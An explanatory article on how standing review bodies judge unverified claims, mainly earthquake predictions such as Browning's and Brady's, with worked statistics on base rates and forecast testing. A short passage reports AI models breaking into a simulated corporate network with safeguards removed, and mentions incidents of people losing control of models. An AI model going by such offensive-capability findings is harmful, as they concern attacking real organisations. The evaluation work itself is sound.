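# How standing bodies evaluate unverified claims of dangerous technical capability

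## What a standing review body is and what it reviews

In late 1989 newspapers reported that Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, expected a damaging earthquake near Memphis, Tennessee, in early December 1990. He based the prediction on a calculation of tides. As the date approached, thousands of people across seven states contacted earthquake offices about it.

The United States already had a committee of scientists for such questions, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which advises the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes. About two weeks before the predicted date, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a working group convened by NEPEC had found "absolutely no scientific basis" for the prediction, and the earthquake did not occur.

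The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) is a standing body, meaning a permanent group with a mandate to review claims as they arise. A claim here is a statement that nobody has yet verified, such as that an event will happen or that someone has or lacks a certain capability. The claimant is the person, company or state that makes it. Other standing bodies review claims about asteroids that might hit the Earth and about suspected nuclear weapons programmes. Since 2023, governments have also set them up for artificial intelligence (AI), where claims are often about whether a new model can do something dangerous.

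A standing review body continues to work after it reports, whereas governments appoint many expert panels to answer a single question and disband them once they have reported. The United Nations has used both forms for AI. Its High-Level Advisory Body on AI started in 2023 and ended after delivering a report in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, must report every year. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to the "time-bound" body before it.

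Members of a standing body can write their rules before they know whose claim the rules will hurt, and they can return to a claim when new evidence arrives. Over the years they also build up a record of verdicts that outsiders can check, which a panel with a single case cannot do. A one-off panel, however, can consist of exactly the right specialists. A standing body can combine the two forms by appointing a temporary panel. NEPEC appointed eight people in January 2011 to assess the earthquake hazard around New Madrid, Missouri, and took up their report in April, according to USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)*. A standing body can also be interrupted, and NEPEC had to start again with a newly seated membership in 2006.

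### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that an event will happen. It comes with a deadline, so waiting settles it. Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, predicted an earthquake of magnitude greater than 9 off Peru, with 28 June 1981 as the likeliest date, and the day passed quietly. (The story is in LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future*, a textbook chapter on earthquake forecasting.)

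Better measurements can largely settle an event claim long before its deadline. On 29 January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers, estimated a 1.3% chance that a newly found asteroid would strike the Earth almost eight years later (*Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, 2025). Further observations raised the estimate to 3.1% on 18 February, then lowered it to 0.004% by 23 February, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

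A missed deadline does less to refute a prediction that was stated as a probability. Browning gave his New Madrid earthquake a 50% chance, so even if that figure was right, no earthquake was just as likely. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues, 1993) lists two further predictions, for Tokyo and for the Hayward fault in California, each also at roughly 50%. Three 50% predictions all fail one time in eight, so by his figures there was an 87% chance of at least one of these earthquakes. According to David Stewart, who had spoken with him, Browning was also virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north. The USGS catalogue for 25 November to 10 December 1990 lists no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more anywhere on Earth. That is weak evidence against the 50% claim taken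 alone, but very strong evidence against the near-certain one.

Proving that a capability exists takes one good demonstration. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network its staff built as a target for AI attackers. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Such a test can give an answer quickly once it is built. This one took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

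The results apply only to the test conditions, though. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

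Failed tests cannot prove that a capability is absent. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the same test in every attempt. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. More attempts lower that probability, but they don't rule out the possibility that the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance. The institute described even its successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Each serious attempt that fails makes a claim of absence more credible, but a single success disproves it.

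Standing bodies also review claims that a forecasting or testing method works, meaning that it gives right answers more often than chance would. One success cannot settle such a claim, and one failure usually cannot either. In June 1988 the Soviet scientist V. I. Keilis-Borok presented NEPEC with a procedure that searched earthquake records for warning patterns. One version had found its pattern before 40 of 51 strong earthquakes. But Updike (1989) reported in *Proceedings of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* that the team had adjusted the procedure to fit past records. A fair test therefore needed new earthquakes, and strong ones are rare. Testing claims of this kind can take a decade or more. The geophysicists Yan Kagan and Dave Jackson took a 1979 forecast of which quiet stretches of the Pacific's subduction zones were due to rupture, compared it with the next ten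 years of earthquakes, and found a poor match.

An announcement often contains more than one claim. Browning predicted an earthquake, and he based the prediction on the idea that peaks in the tides set off earthquakes where the crust is already under strain. Before December 1990, NEPEC could assess only this method. An earthquake on the predicted day would have made the prediction true but left the method nearly as doubtful as before.

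### False alarms and misses

Reviewers can err by endorsing a false claim, called a false alarm, or by dismissing a true one, called a miss. These terms have their everyday meanings when the claim is that a danger exists, as with an earthquake prediction. When the claim is that a danger is absent, the consequences are reversed. If reviewers endorse a developer's false statement that its model cannot help with an attack, the error is a false alarm by this definition, but it leaves a real danger unnoticed.

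NEPEC rejected Browning's prediction, so it raised no false alarm, but much of the public acted on the prediction anyway. Their response gives an idea of the expense and disruption a false alarm can cause. In Missouri alone, Spence and colleagues report, homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies, and school closures caused up to 40,000 absences on the predicted day, 3 December. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before that date and about 50 a day afterwards. Some of this spending was useful, because the region has a history of very large earthquakes and the policies provided real cover. Spence and colleagues leave open whether the episode improved or harmed preparedness in the long run.

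The harm from missing a real danger comes later than the harm from a false alarm and can be far larger, because people who could have prepared did not. It is also harder to foresee. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* states that governments need evidence in order to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel nonetheless required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule reduces false alarms but allows more misses, because a danger that few people have studied will rarely have a consensus behind it.

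With the evidence fixed, a body can only trade one error for the other. A little algebra shows where the line should fall. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of staying silent about a real danger and *F* the cost of warning about an unreal one. Warning is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

IAWN issues a notification when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. At a 1% chance, notifying does less expected harm than staying silent if a miss is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is easy to believe here, because the asteroid could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away and the notice only tells space agencies to keep watching. It would be much less obvious for a warning that led to the evacuation of a city.

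### Judging a claim and deciding what to do

Standing bodies mostly assess how likely a claim is to be true and leave others to decide what to do about it. NEPEC advises the Director of the USGS, who decides whether and when to issue a prediction. IAWN reports the odds of an impact to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which handles the response. The United Nations describes its AI panel's work as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

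There are good reasons to separate evaluating a claim from deciding how to respond. The response depends on the possible losses and who would bear them, and seismologists and computer scientists have no special authority on those questions. A reviewer who also had to order the evacuation might be tempted to adjust the probability to fit the order. The Peruvian case roughly followed this division. Peru's government asked the United States to evaluate Brady's prediction, and NEPEC met in January 1981 and rejected it. John Filson, a USGS official, then made a point of being in Lima on the predicted day to reassure the public.

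The separation is never complete. IAWN's 1% threshold reflects a judgment about costs, as the inequality above shows. Publishing a verdict also has effects. NEPEC's rejection of Browning's prediction "inadvertently built up the story", according to LibreTexts. Some 30 television and radio vans went to New Madrid to wait for the earthquake.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Suppose now that a body has endorsed a claim. The chance that the claim is true depends on how good the reviewers are, but it also depends on the base rate, which is how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. Bayes' rule combines the two. In words: take the share of all claims that are true and win endorsement, and divide it by the share of all claims that win endorsement, true and false together. In symbols, with *T* for "the claim is true" and *E* for "the reviewers endorse it":

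P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(T | E) is the probability that the claim is true given that the reviewers endorse it.

In a hypothetical example, a review body endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and 2% of the claims it receives are true. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are true and 980 are false. The body endorses 18 of the true claims and 98 of the false ones, so only 18 of the 116 endorsed claims, or about 16%, are true. The share is this low, even though the body judges 90% of claims correctly, because false claims are so common that a tenth of them outnumber all the true ones.

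The same reviewers, with the same skill, give very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Chance that an endorsed claim is true | Chance that a rejected claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

When true claims are rare, rejecting more false claims does the most to make endorsements reliable. In the example, where 2% of claims are true, catching every true claim would raise the chance that an endorsed claim is true only from 16% to 17%. Endorsing 1% of false claims instead of 10% would raise it to 65%. In practice, stricter reviewers also tend to miss more true claims.

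Finding the base rate is the hard part, because the reviewer has to choose which class of claims to compare this one with. Browning's prediction could reasonably be compared with other earthquake predictions from outside seismology. The USGS once paid for a study of every nonscientific forecast it could find, and the preliminary results showed no correlation between human forecasts and actual earthquakes. Claims about AI are harder because the base rate changes. A capability that no model had in the spring may be common by winter, so a base rate taken from older models would be too low. The AI Security Institute, for example, described a rapid advance in cyber capability between April and December 2026.

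### The bodies and what sets them to work

Each standing body has its own trigger for a review, and none reviews every rumour. The USGS may ask NEPEC for quick advice during a run of earthquakes, or for its view on a particular prediction (Blanpied and Arrowsmith, 2026, *NEPEC*). California has its own council, and Cal OES's *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* sets out who can convene it. The EU's panel on AI can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", which is a reasoned warning about a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The European Commission also records a special meeting of that panel on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models.

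| Body | Claims | Trigger | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPEC (United States) | Earthquake predictions and forecasting methods | A question from the USGS, or a fast-moving earthquake sequence | Advice to the USGS |
| California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council | Possible foreshocks; predictions for California | The State Geologist or the director of the state's emergency office | Advice to the state |
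| IAWN | Possible asteroid impacts | Impact chance above 1%, object larger than about 10 metres | Notifications, with updates as the odds change |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | States' declarations about their nuclear material | Safeguards agreements with states | Inspection findings and yearly conclusions |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | What the most advanced AI models can do | Access to a model, often before its release | Test results |
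| Scientific Panel under the EU AI Act | Systemic risks from general-purpose AI models | Signs of such a risk; the AI Office's need for advice | Qualified alerts and advice |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (United Nations) | Evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | A yearly cycle, plus topics the panel chooses | Annual report and thematic briefs |

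## How a claim is submitted and reviewed: earthquake prediction councils

In 1976 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that scientists might routinely issue reliable earthquake predictions within ten years, at least in areas with plenty of instruments. People were already announcing predictions, and officials did not know how seriously to take them. The National Academies' *Recommendations* therefore called for a formal body to evaluate every earthquake prediction. The body would act as a "filter" between the people who issue predictions and the people who must react to them, without censoring anyone or making predictions itself. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) took on this role within a few years.

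The panel also defined what such a body should accept as a prediction. The National Academies' *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?* requires a range of magnitudes, an area and a time interval, stated precisely enough that people can easily judge afterwards whether the prediction came true. The scientist should also give a level of confidence. A prediction without a place is nearly worthless, because about 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 happen around the world each year. The panel allowed long intervals. A prediction for the next 25 years can justify a stricter building code, though it is no use for evacuating a building.

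### From referral to advice

Anyone can send NEPEC a prediction, but few predictions get a full review. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* reports that NEPEC received about 300 between 1977 and the summer of 1990 and fully investigated only those it thought had some scientific validity. The 1976 panel had wanted the new body to evaluate even low-confidence predictions. NEPEC's selectiveness is understandable, since its members have other jobs and a review can make a weak claim look important. But it means that a prediction with no scientific merit gets no official answer, even if it has a large public following.

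NEPEC's definition of a prediction is close to the panel's. A prediction must give the time, place and magnitude of a future earthquake, with an analysis of the uncertainty in each. A notice in USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (2015) announced that the council would finalise a statement on how to pose and test predictions. The council approved this detailed public guidance a year later, as USGS's *Recommendations from NEPEC on evaluating earthquake predictions* (2016), 40 years after the panel's definition.

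The Director of the USGS appoints NEPEC's members. The charter summarised in NEPEC's 1993 *Proceedings* provided for a chair, a vice-chair and 8 to 12 other members. The chair could not work for the USGS, and at least half of the members had to come from outside it. In 1993, seven of the 13 members were from outside. The USGS website currently lists 11 members, seven of them from outside the agency, including one from New Zealand and one from the United Kingdom. The agency has also invited the public to nominate members, as in its *Call for Nominations for the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (2019).

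NEPEC usually hands the detailed work to a working group, which can include outside specialists. Council members who serve on the group do not vote when the council evaluates the group's results, so they cannot approve their own report. This rule does not cover every conflict of interest. When the council discussed a critical review of a USGS prediction for Parkfield, California, in June 1993, William Bakun took part as a council member, although he and a colleague had made the prediction.

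The council sends its advice to the USGS, and the claimant also learns of it. After NEPEC reviewed V. I. Keilis-Borok's method in 1988, its chair sent the council's evaluation to the Director, and a USGS official sent Keilis-Borok a telex about the recommendations. The USGS published both messages and Keilis-Borok's reply in the proceedings of the meeting.

Meetings are normally open to the public. The USGS announces them in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and anyone can ask for time to speak. The law lets the council meet without advance notice when a matter is urgent. The USGS used this exemption in September 2020, when a swarm of small earthquakes began near the southern end of the San Andreas fault and it needed quick advice on which published models it could use to forecast what might come next.

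### Brady and Spence: a hearing without an agreed text

Brian Brady's prediction for Peru came from his work on rock bursts, which are sudden, violent fractures in mines. Hough (2010) reconstructs his reasoning in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*. Brady believed that rock bursts and earthquakes were the same process at different scales. Small cracks in a mine became more frequent before a rock burst and then suddenly subsided, so he expected the same pattern before an earthquake. In October 1974 a magnitude 8.1 earthquake struck near Lima, and its aftershocks stopped abruptly in November. Brady took this as a sign that a much larger earthquake was coming. William Spence, a seismologist at the USGS, studied the offshore fault, concluded that it could produce one, and backed the prediction.

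The prediction met the 1976 definition at any given moment, but it kept changing. Hough and The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* between them record these versions:

| When Brady stated it | What he predicted |
|---|---|
| August 1977 | Magnitude 8.4 near Lima in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | Magnitude 9.2, give or take 0.2, in late October to November 1981 |
| May 1980 | A major earthquake in August 1981 and a second in May 1982 |
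| By early March 1981 | Major earthquakes on 10 August and 15 September 1981 |
| April 1981 | Magnitude 8.2 to 8.4 on 28 June 1981, then magnitude 9 or more |
| By late June 1981 | The first date moves to 10 July |

By the spring of 1980, experts at the USGS agreed that the prediction of a large earthquake in Peru had no sound statistical or physical basis, but nobody wanted to attack it in public. Rob Wesson, a senior USGS official, asked in a letter who would want to state that Peru would have no large earthquake in the next few years. His worry was reasonable, because the public can easily mistake the rejection of a prediction for an all-clear. Meanwhile, the head of the Peruvian Red Cross had asked the United States for emergency supplies, and the Peruvian press had learned that the request included 100,000 body bags.

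NEPEC held its hearing in Golden, Colorado, on 26 and 27 January 1981, with television crews present. Brady had expected two days to make his case, but Clarence Allen, the chair, suggested that Brady and Spence finish in five hours. Brady then presented new ideas involving magnetic forces and equations that he compared to Einstein's. The members had received nothing about these ideas in advance, and Allen stopped him because nobody could follow. The next morning the Rocky Mountain News reported that the members could not understand Brady's mathematics, and quoted an admirer of his at the US disaster-aid office who likened him to Einstein.

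On the second day the members pressed Brady for equations, and he eventually wrote one that made the length of the warning pattern proportional to the size of the coming earthquake. But he had identified a pattern of about eight years before the roughly magnitude 6.5 earthquake at Sylmar, California, in 1971, and a pattern of only seven years off Peru, where he was predicting a vastly larger earthquake. He replied that other factors, such as temperature, also mattered. The council concluded that neither the data nor the theory, as far as Brady had presented it, supported the times, places and magnitudes he predicted. It added that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day.

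Three social scientists later wrote a book about the affair, which they saw as an example of the hostility that established scientists often show to ideas that threaten their own. The tone of the hearing partly supports this view. Wesson, for example, asked how the panel could be sure that the prediction didn't come from the Tibetan Book of the Dead. But the problem with the seven years was an inconsistency within Brady's own theory, which anyone could see without accepting conventional seismology. The more practical failure was that the council had no complete written version of the theory to read before the hearing.

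In March The Christian Science Monitor reported that Peru could now relax, but the newspaper's *The perils of predicting earthquakes* acknowledged that Peru had not done so. When John Filson of the USGS reached Lima in late June, he found that property values had dropped sharply and that his hotel had about a third of its normal bookings. Olson and Olson's (2001) *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, however, found that anxiety was widespread but people changed their behaviour relatively little, and that a rise in insurance cover was temporary. Both accounts may well be right, since Filson saw the capital for four days at the height of the scare.

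Spence withdrew his support in June, after an expected foreshock did not occur. Brady issued a formal retraction on 20 July. Filson had feared that Brady would keep moving the date until an earthquake happened to match it, and that many people would then believe the theory.

### Browning: a correct verdict that came late

Iben Browning never submitted his prediction to anyone, so NEPEC's working group had to assemble it from remarks in his newsletter and in talks to business groups. In the group's version, he expected an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. But in a videotaped interview that a company sold, he put the magnitude at 7 or more, possibly as high as 8.

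On 18 May 1990 a consortium of emergency agencies from the central states asked NEPEC to evaluate the prediction. NEPEC declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant. In July the St. Louis Post-Dispatch ran an article headlined "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", which quoted David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university and had previously run the consortium. His endorsement allowed reporters to present the matter as a dispute between scientists. The USGS did not ask NEPEC for a full evaluation until 20 September. The working group wrote its report in less than two weeks, and the agencies released it on 18 October, five months after the consortium's request.

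The working group tested the theory using Browning's method of calculating tides. It found that the tidal force expected in December was within 1% of peaks in December 1964 and December 1982, and that no significant earthquakes had occurred on those dates. The change in stress was about 0.3 millibars, less than ordinary weather often causes. The group also estimated the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the region in any two-day period at about 1 in 60,000, so Browning's 50% was about 30,000 times the normal risk.

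Browning's reputation rested on earlier predictions, which the group also checked. He claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989 in a talk ten days beforehand. On a tape of the talk, he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two. Six days before Mount St. Helens erupted, he had also told an audience in Oregon that an eruption was likely. By then one side of the volcano was bulging outwards by about two metres a day, and geologists were publicly warning of an eruption.

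Newspapers covered the report widely, but even more schools announced after its release that they would close. Schools had reasons to close even if they did not believe Browning. Most of the affected states paid schools according to attendance, and many parents planned to keep their children at home, so staying open could cost a school some of its funding. One district said it was closing mainly because of community pressure. To worried parents, the closings then looked like confirmation of the prediction.

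*How the media covered the "earthquake"* (Weathers, 1991) describes how newspapers in the region reported the prediction, then the insurance sales and earthquake drills that followed, and then the public's reaction to those reports. The newspapers also quoted seismologists who rejected the prediction, and they put NEPEC's verdict on their front pages. The Commercial Appeal in Memphis printed a disclaimer with its daily "Quake Watch" series, which also covered rumours of boiling lakes.

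Spence and colleagues believe the verdict came too late and got too little publicity. Since it made front pages, the delay seems the better explanation. Scientists had also been saying that nobody can predict earthquakes but that a damaging one is always possible, and many people took the second point to mean that Browning might be right. Agencies handed out hundreds of thousands of leaflets on how to prepare, nearly all of which left out NEPEC's conclusion. Only Memphis State University systematically enclosed a rebuttal.

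The same account suggests that people in Memphis were calmer as a result, but the evidence is weak. The account calls this a subjective impression, and one of its writers, Arch Johnston, directed the university centre that sent out the rebuttals. In early December the Peabody Hotel in Memphis, usually full before Christmas, was about 15% occupied.

William Spence, the lead author, was the seismologist who had supported Brady a decade earlier. He and his colleagues concluded that in both Peru and Missouri, a late scientific judgment had let public attention to a prediction grow unchecked. They proposed that press officers alert senior scientists when coverage of a doubtful prediction starts to grow, so that two to four people could quickly prepare a clear response. Public attention would then be enough to start a review, even if the prediction had no scientific merit.

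### California's council and its narrower question

California already had a group for evaluating predictions, the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (CEPEC), when the 1976 panel recommended a national one. CEPEC typically assesses whether a burst of small earthquakes has raised the chance of a large one nearby over the next few days, so it usually has to meet within hours, which it can do by phone. It held 17 meetings about seismic activity between 1986 and 2016.

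In late September 2016, a swarm of small earthquakes began near Bombay Beach, on the Salton Sea, close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault. After consulting CEPEC, the state announced a 0.03% to 1% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more would follow on that fault within seven days. The top of the range was more than 30 times the bottom, which showed how little anyone knew. The announcement expired on a fixed date, so nobody had to withdraw it. No large earthquake followed, but because one was unlikely even at the top of the range, its absence is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was good.

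CEPEC evaluates predictions too. It reviewed one by Keilis-Borok in 2004 and another in 2015, after an earthquake at La Habra, near Los Angeles. Both times it advised no action, and both predictions failed. According to Wikipedia's article on the council, as of 2019 neither CEPEC nor the state had ever advised anyone to act on an earthquake prediction. CEPEC has therefore raised no false alarms over predictions, but it has also never reviewed one that came true, which would be a harder test.

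The two councils' work overlaps. They met jointly in 2009 to discuss how to estimate the chance of a large earthquake after a possible foreshock. Ten years later the USGS was still asking NEPEC to comment on what each council's role should be.

### Review by mail: the seismologists' association

In about 1990, the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior (IASPEI) set up a slower procedure for reviewing proposed precursors, which are changes, such as a drop in a well's water level, that might show an earthquake is coming. Since no predicted date was approaching, the reviewers could work on paper and take their time.

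The procedure began when someone nominated a precursor and supplied the published evidence. Specialists reviewed the nomination by mail, and a panel wrote an opinion based on their reviews. The original researcher could reply. The panel either placed the precursor on a preliminary list of significant precursors, rejected it, or left it undecided. By the late 1990s the association had considered 40 nominations and put five on the list. Two of the five were each based on a single observation.

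IASPEI warned that a place on the list did not guarantee that a precursor was real, and that a rejection did not prove it false. The panel could judge only the evidence it was given. Strong earthquakes are rare enough that a good case might rest on one well and one earthquake, and could therefore be a coincidence. A real precursor could also fail review because its discoverer had too few instruments or had documented the measurements badly. The panel classed some of these cases as undecided instead of rejecting them.

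This kind of procedure would have suited Brady's theory because it would have required him to write down his equation before anyone met with him. It could not have handled Browning's prediction, because the predicted date was months away and his audience was not waiting for a journal article.

### When a standing body stops meeting

NEPEC has not always been available to review predictions. In June 1993 Wesson told the council that most members' terms were about to expire. The USGS was arranging to reappoint them for a limited period so that the council could still respond to an emergency. The council later lapsed, and when its new members held their first call in March 2006, the agenda included the reasons for re-establishing it. Keilis-Borok made his 2004 prediction during this gap, but CEPEC could review it because it concerned southern California. Most other states have no council of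 their own.

After 2006 NEPEC met in most years, but its work had changed. The USGS lists nine NEPEC reports from 2007 to 2020, and none is about an outsider's prediction. Most are about the agency's own forecasting, especially the aftershock probabilities it publishes. A typical example is the *Letter Report to the USGS Earthquake Hazards Program* (2017), which answers questions from the USGS about forecasting across the country.

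NEPEC's list of meetings ends with a phone call on 23 September 2021. The USGS has since made NEPEC, once an independent advisory committee, a standing subcommittee of the Scientific Earthquake Studies Advisory Committee. Although the list shows no later meetings, Blanpied and Arrowsmith described the council's current work in August 2026. It includes the use of machine learning in earthquake forecasting and prediction, and plans for communicating with the public in the Pacific Northwest. But without published summaries, outsiders cannot check what the council has concluded.

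The work on machine learning raises the same problem that NEPEC met in 1988, when Keilis-Borok's team had adjusted its procedure to fit past earthquakes. A machine-learning model can have thousands of adjustable parameters or more, so it can closely match a catalogue of past earthquakes without being able to predict future ones.

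## Testing a prediction against chance

Even a predictor with no skill will be right sometimes. Dave Jackson, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, gives the example of a prediction that an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more would strike during 1996 in a large box around California. The wording names the magnitude scale, the earthquake catalogue and the time zone, so nobody could argue about the outcome. However, earthquakes of that size happen in the box about 1.5 times a year. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

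1 − e^(−1.5) = 0.78

Anyone could make this prediction and have a 78% chance of success.

Several hits are better evidence than one. Suppose that an earthquake of the stated size falls in the stated window 20% of the time anyway, and that someone with no skill makes five separate predictions of this kind. The chances of a good score are:

| Hits out of five | Probability by luck |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 = 5.12% |
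| 4 | 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 = 0.64% |
| 5 | 0.2^5 = 0.03% |
| 3 or more | 5.8% |

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to arrange three or four hits among five tries.

The 5.8% chance of succeeding by luck applies to one predictor whom the tester chose in advance. If 20 unskilled people each make five predictions, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them scores three or more, and newspapers will probably write about that one. The chance that a successful predictor is skilled also depends on the base rate of skill, so it can't be read off the 5.8% figure as 94%. If only 2% of predictors are skilled, and their predictions come true 80% of the time, about one in four of those who score three or more would be skilled.

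The result also depends heavily on the 20% figure. If such earthquakes fell in the window 40% of the time, an unskilled predictor would score three or more hits 32% of the time.

### Jackson's three tests

A tester therefore needs a null hypothesis, an account of what would happen if the claimed skill did not exist. Seismologists have usually used a Poisson process, in which earthquakes happen independently at a steady average rate. That rate should vary from place to place, because most strong earthquakes occur in a small part of the world and anyone could otherwise appear skilled by always naming Japan or Chile.

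Jackson sets out three tests for forecasts that give probabilities. A forecast covers *n* zones and gives zone *i* a probability *pᵢ* of at least one qualifying earthquake. The null hypothesis gives that zone a probability *qᵢ*. The outcome *cᵢ* is 1 if a qualifying earthquake happened there during the test period and 0 if not.

The number test, or N test, uses only the total:

N = Σ *cᵢ*

The tester uses the forecast's probabilities to simulate thousands of possible earthquake records, and rejects the forecast if the real total is far from the simulated totals. This catches a forecast of too many or too few earthquakes, but not one that puts the right number in the wrong places.

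The likelihood test, or L test, takes account of where the earthquakes happened:

L = Σ [*cᵢ* log *pᵢ* + (1 − *cᵢ*) log(1 − *pᵢ*)]

L is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the exact record that occurred. The tester again compares the real score with simulated ones, and rejects the forecast if the real score is unusually low. But when every *pᵢ* is below 0.5, a record with no earthquakes gets the highest possible score, as Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003) point out in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*. A forecast of far too many earthquakes can therefore pass the L test, so it should be used together with the N test.

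The likelihood ratio test, or R test, compares the forecast with the null hypothesis:

R = Σ [*cᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) + (1 − *cᵢ*) log((1 − *pᵢ*)/(1 − *qᵢ*))]

A positive R favours the forecast. If the forecast gives a zone a 50% chance of an earthquake and the null hypothesis gives it 10%, an earthquake there adds about 1.6 to R, and the absence of one subtracts about 0.6. The R test shows whether the forecast or the null hypothesis fits the record better, but the better one may still fit badly. With few earthquakes, the test may be unable to reject either.

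Rong and colleagues applied all three tests to a 1991 forecast based on the seismic gap theory, which holds that a stretch of fault becomes more dangerous the longer it stays quiet. The forecast gave probabilities for 98 zones around the Pacific. Over ten years it implied more than 17 earthquakes, while a Poisson null hypothesis implied 3.3. Five occurred. In case the forecast magnitudes were slightly off, the researchers repeated the tests with a threshold half a magnitude lower:

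| Test | Gap forecast, stated magnitudes | Null hypothesis, stated magnitudes | Gap forecast, lower threshold | Null hypothesis, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| L | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| R | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

At the stated magnitudes, the gap forecast passed the L test even though it predicted more than three times as many earthquakes as occurred. At the lower threshold, the null hypothesis fit the data better than the gap forecast, but both fit poorly, and the null hypothesis failed the L test.

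### Clustering and the automatic alarm

Earthquakes do not really follow a Poisson process. Large ones nearly always have aftershocks, and some come after smaller foreshocks. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) shows how a naive rule can exploit this clustering. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more occurs anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 50 kilometres and 21 days.

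They applied the rule to a world catalogue for 2000 to 2004, which contained 2,013 such earthquakes. To avoid treating ordinary aftershocks as successful predictions, they did not count an earthquake if a larger one had struck nearby in the previous 21 days. The rule still predicted 85 earthquakes.

Luen and Stark then tested this result with a method other researchers had used for serious predictions. They kept the alarms fixed, shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times, and counted the successes each time. The highest count was 48, so the estimated probability of getting 85 by luck was below 0.1%, which is highly significant by the usual standard. Yet the rule missed about 96% of the earthquakes, and anyone with a catalogue could apply it.

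The test is flawed because shuffling breaks up the clusters, so it compares the rule with a world in which one earthquake never leads to another. Shuffling also leaves the alarms in place, although different earthquakes would have set off different alarms. The significant result shows that this null hypothesis is wrong, but seismologists already knew that earthquakes cluster. The rule has skill in a narrow sense, because an earthquake raises the chance of another nearby. A method that claims to detect something deeper deserves credit only for the skill it adds beyond what clustering provides.

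Luen and Stark prefer to leave the real earthquake record unchanged and compare a method's success with a simple automatic rule's. Weather forecasters face a similar comparison. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today works fairly well, so a forecaster needs to do better than that.

Other researchers have built clustering into the null hypothesis. Their usual choice is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, in which the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

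λ(*t*) = μ + Σ κ(*mᵢ*) *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

Here μ is a steady background rate. Each past earthquake *i* adds to it by an amount κ that grows with its magnitude *mᵢ*, and *g* makes this effect fade over time. Zhuang and Sornette (2026) write in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* that ETAS has become the standard null hypothesis. They divide predictability into what ETAS already captures, what a new model adds, and what no model has yet captured. A new model can beat a Poisson process by a wide margin and still add nothing to what ETAS already captures.

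Using ETAS as the null hypothesis answers the complaint about clustering. It doesn't resolve Luen and Stark's more basic concern that large earthquakes are too rare for anyone to tell which random model describes them correctly.

### The Molchan diagram

Many methods declare an alarm for some region and period without giving probabilities. A tester can plot a method's results on an error diagram, which Molchan (2008) analyses in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*. The vertical axis shows *n*, the fraction of earthquakes that the method missed, and the horizontal axis shows τ, the fraction of time and space under alarm.

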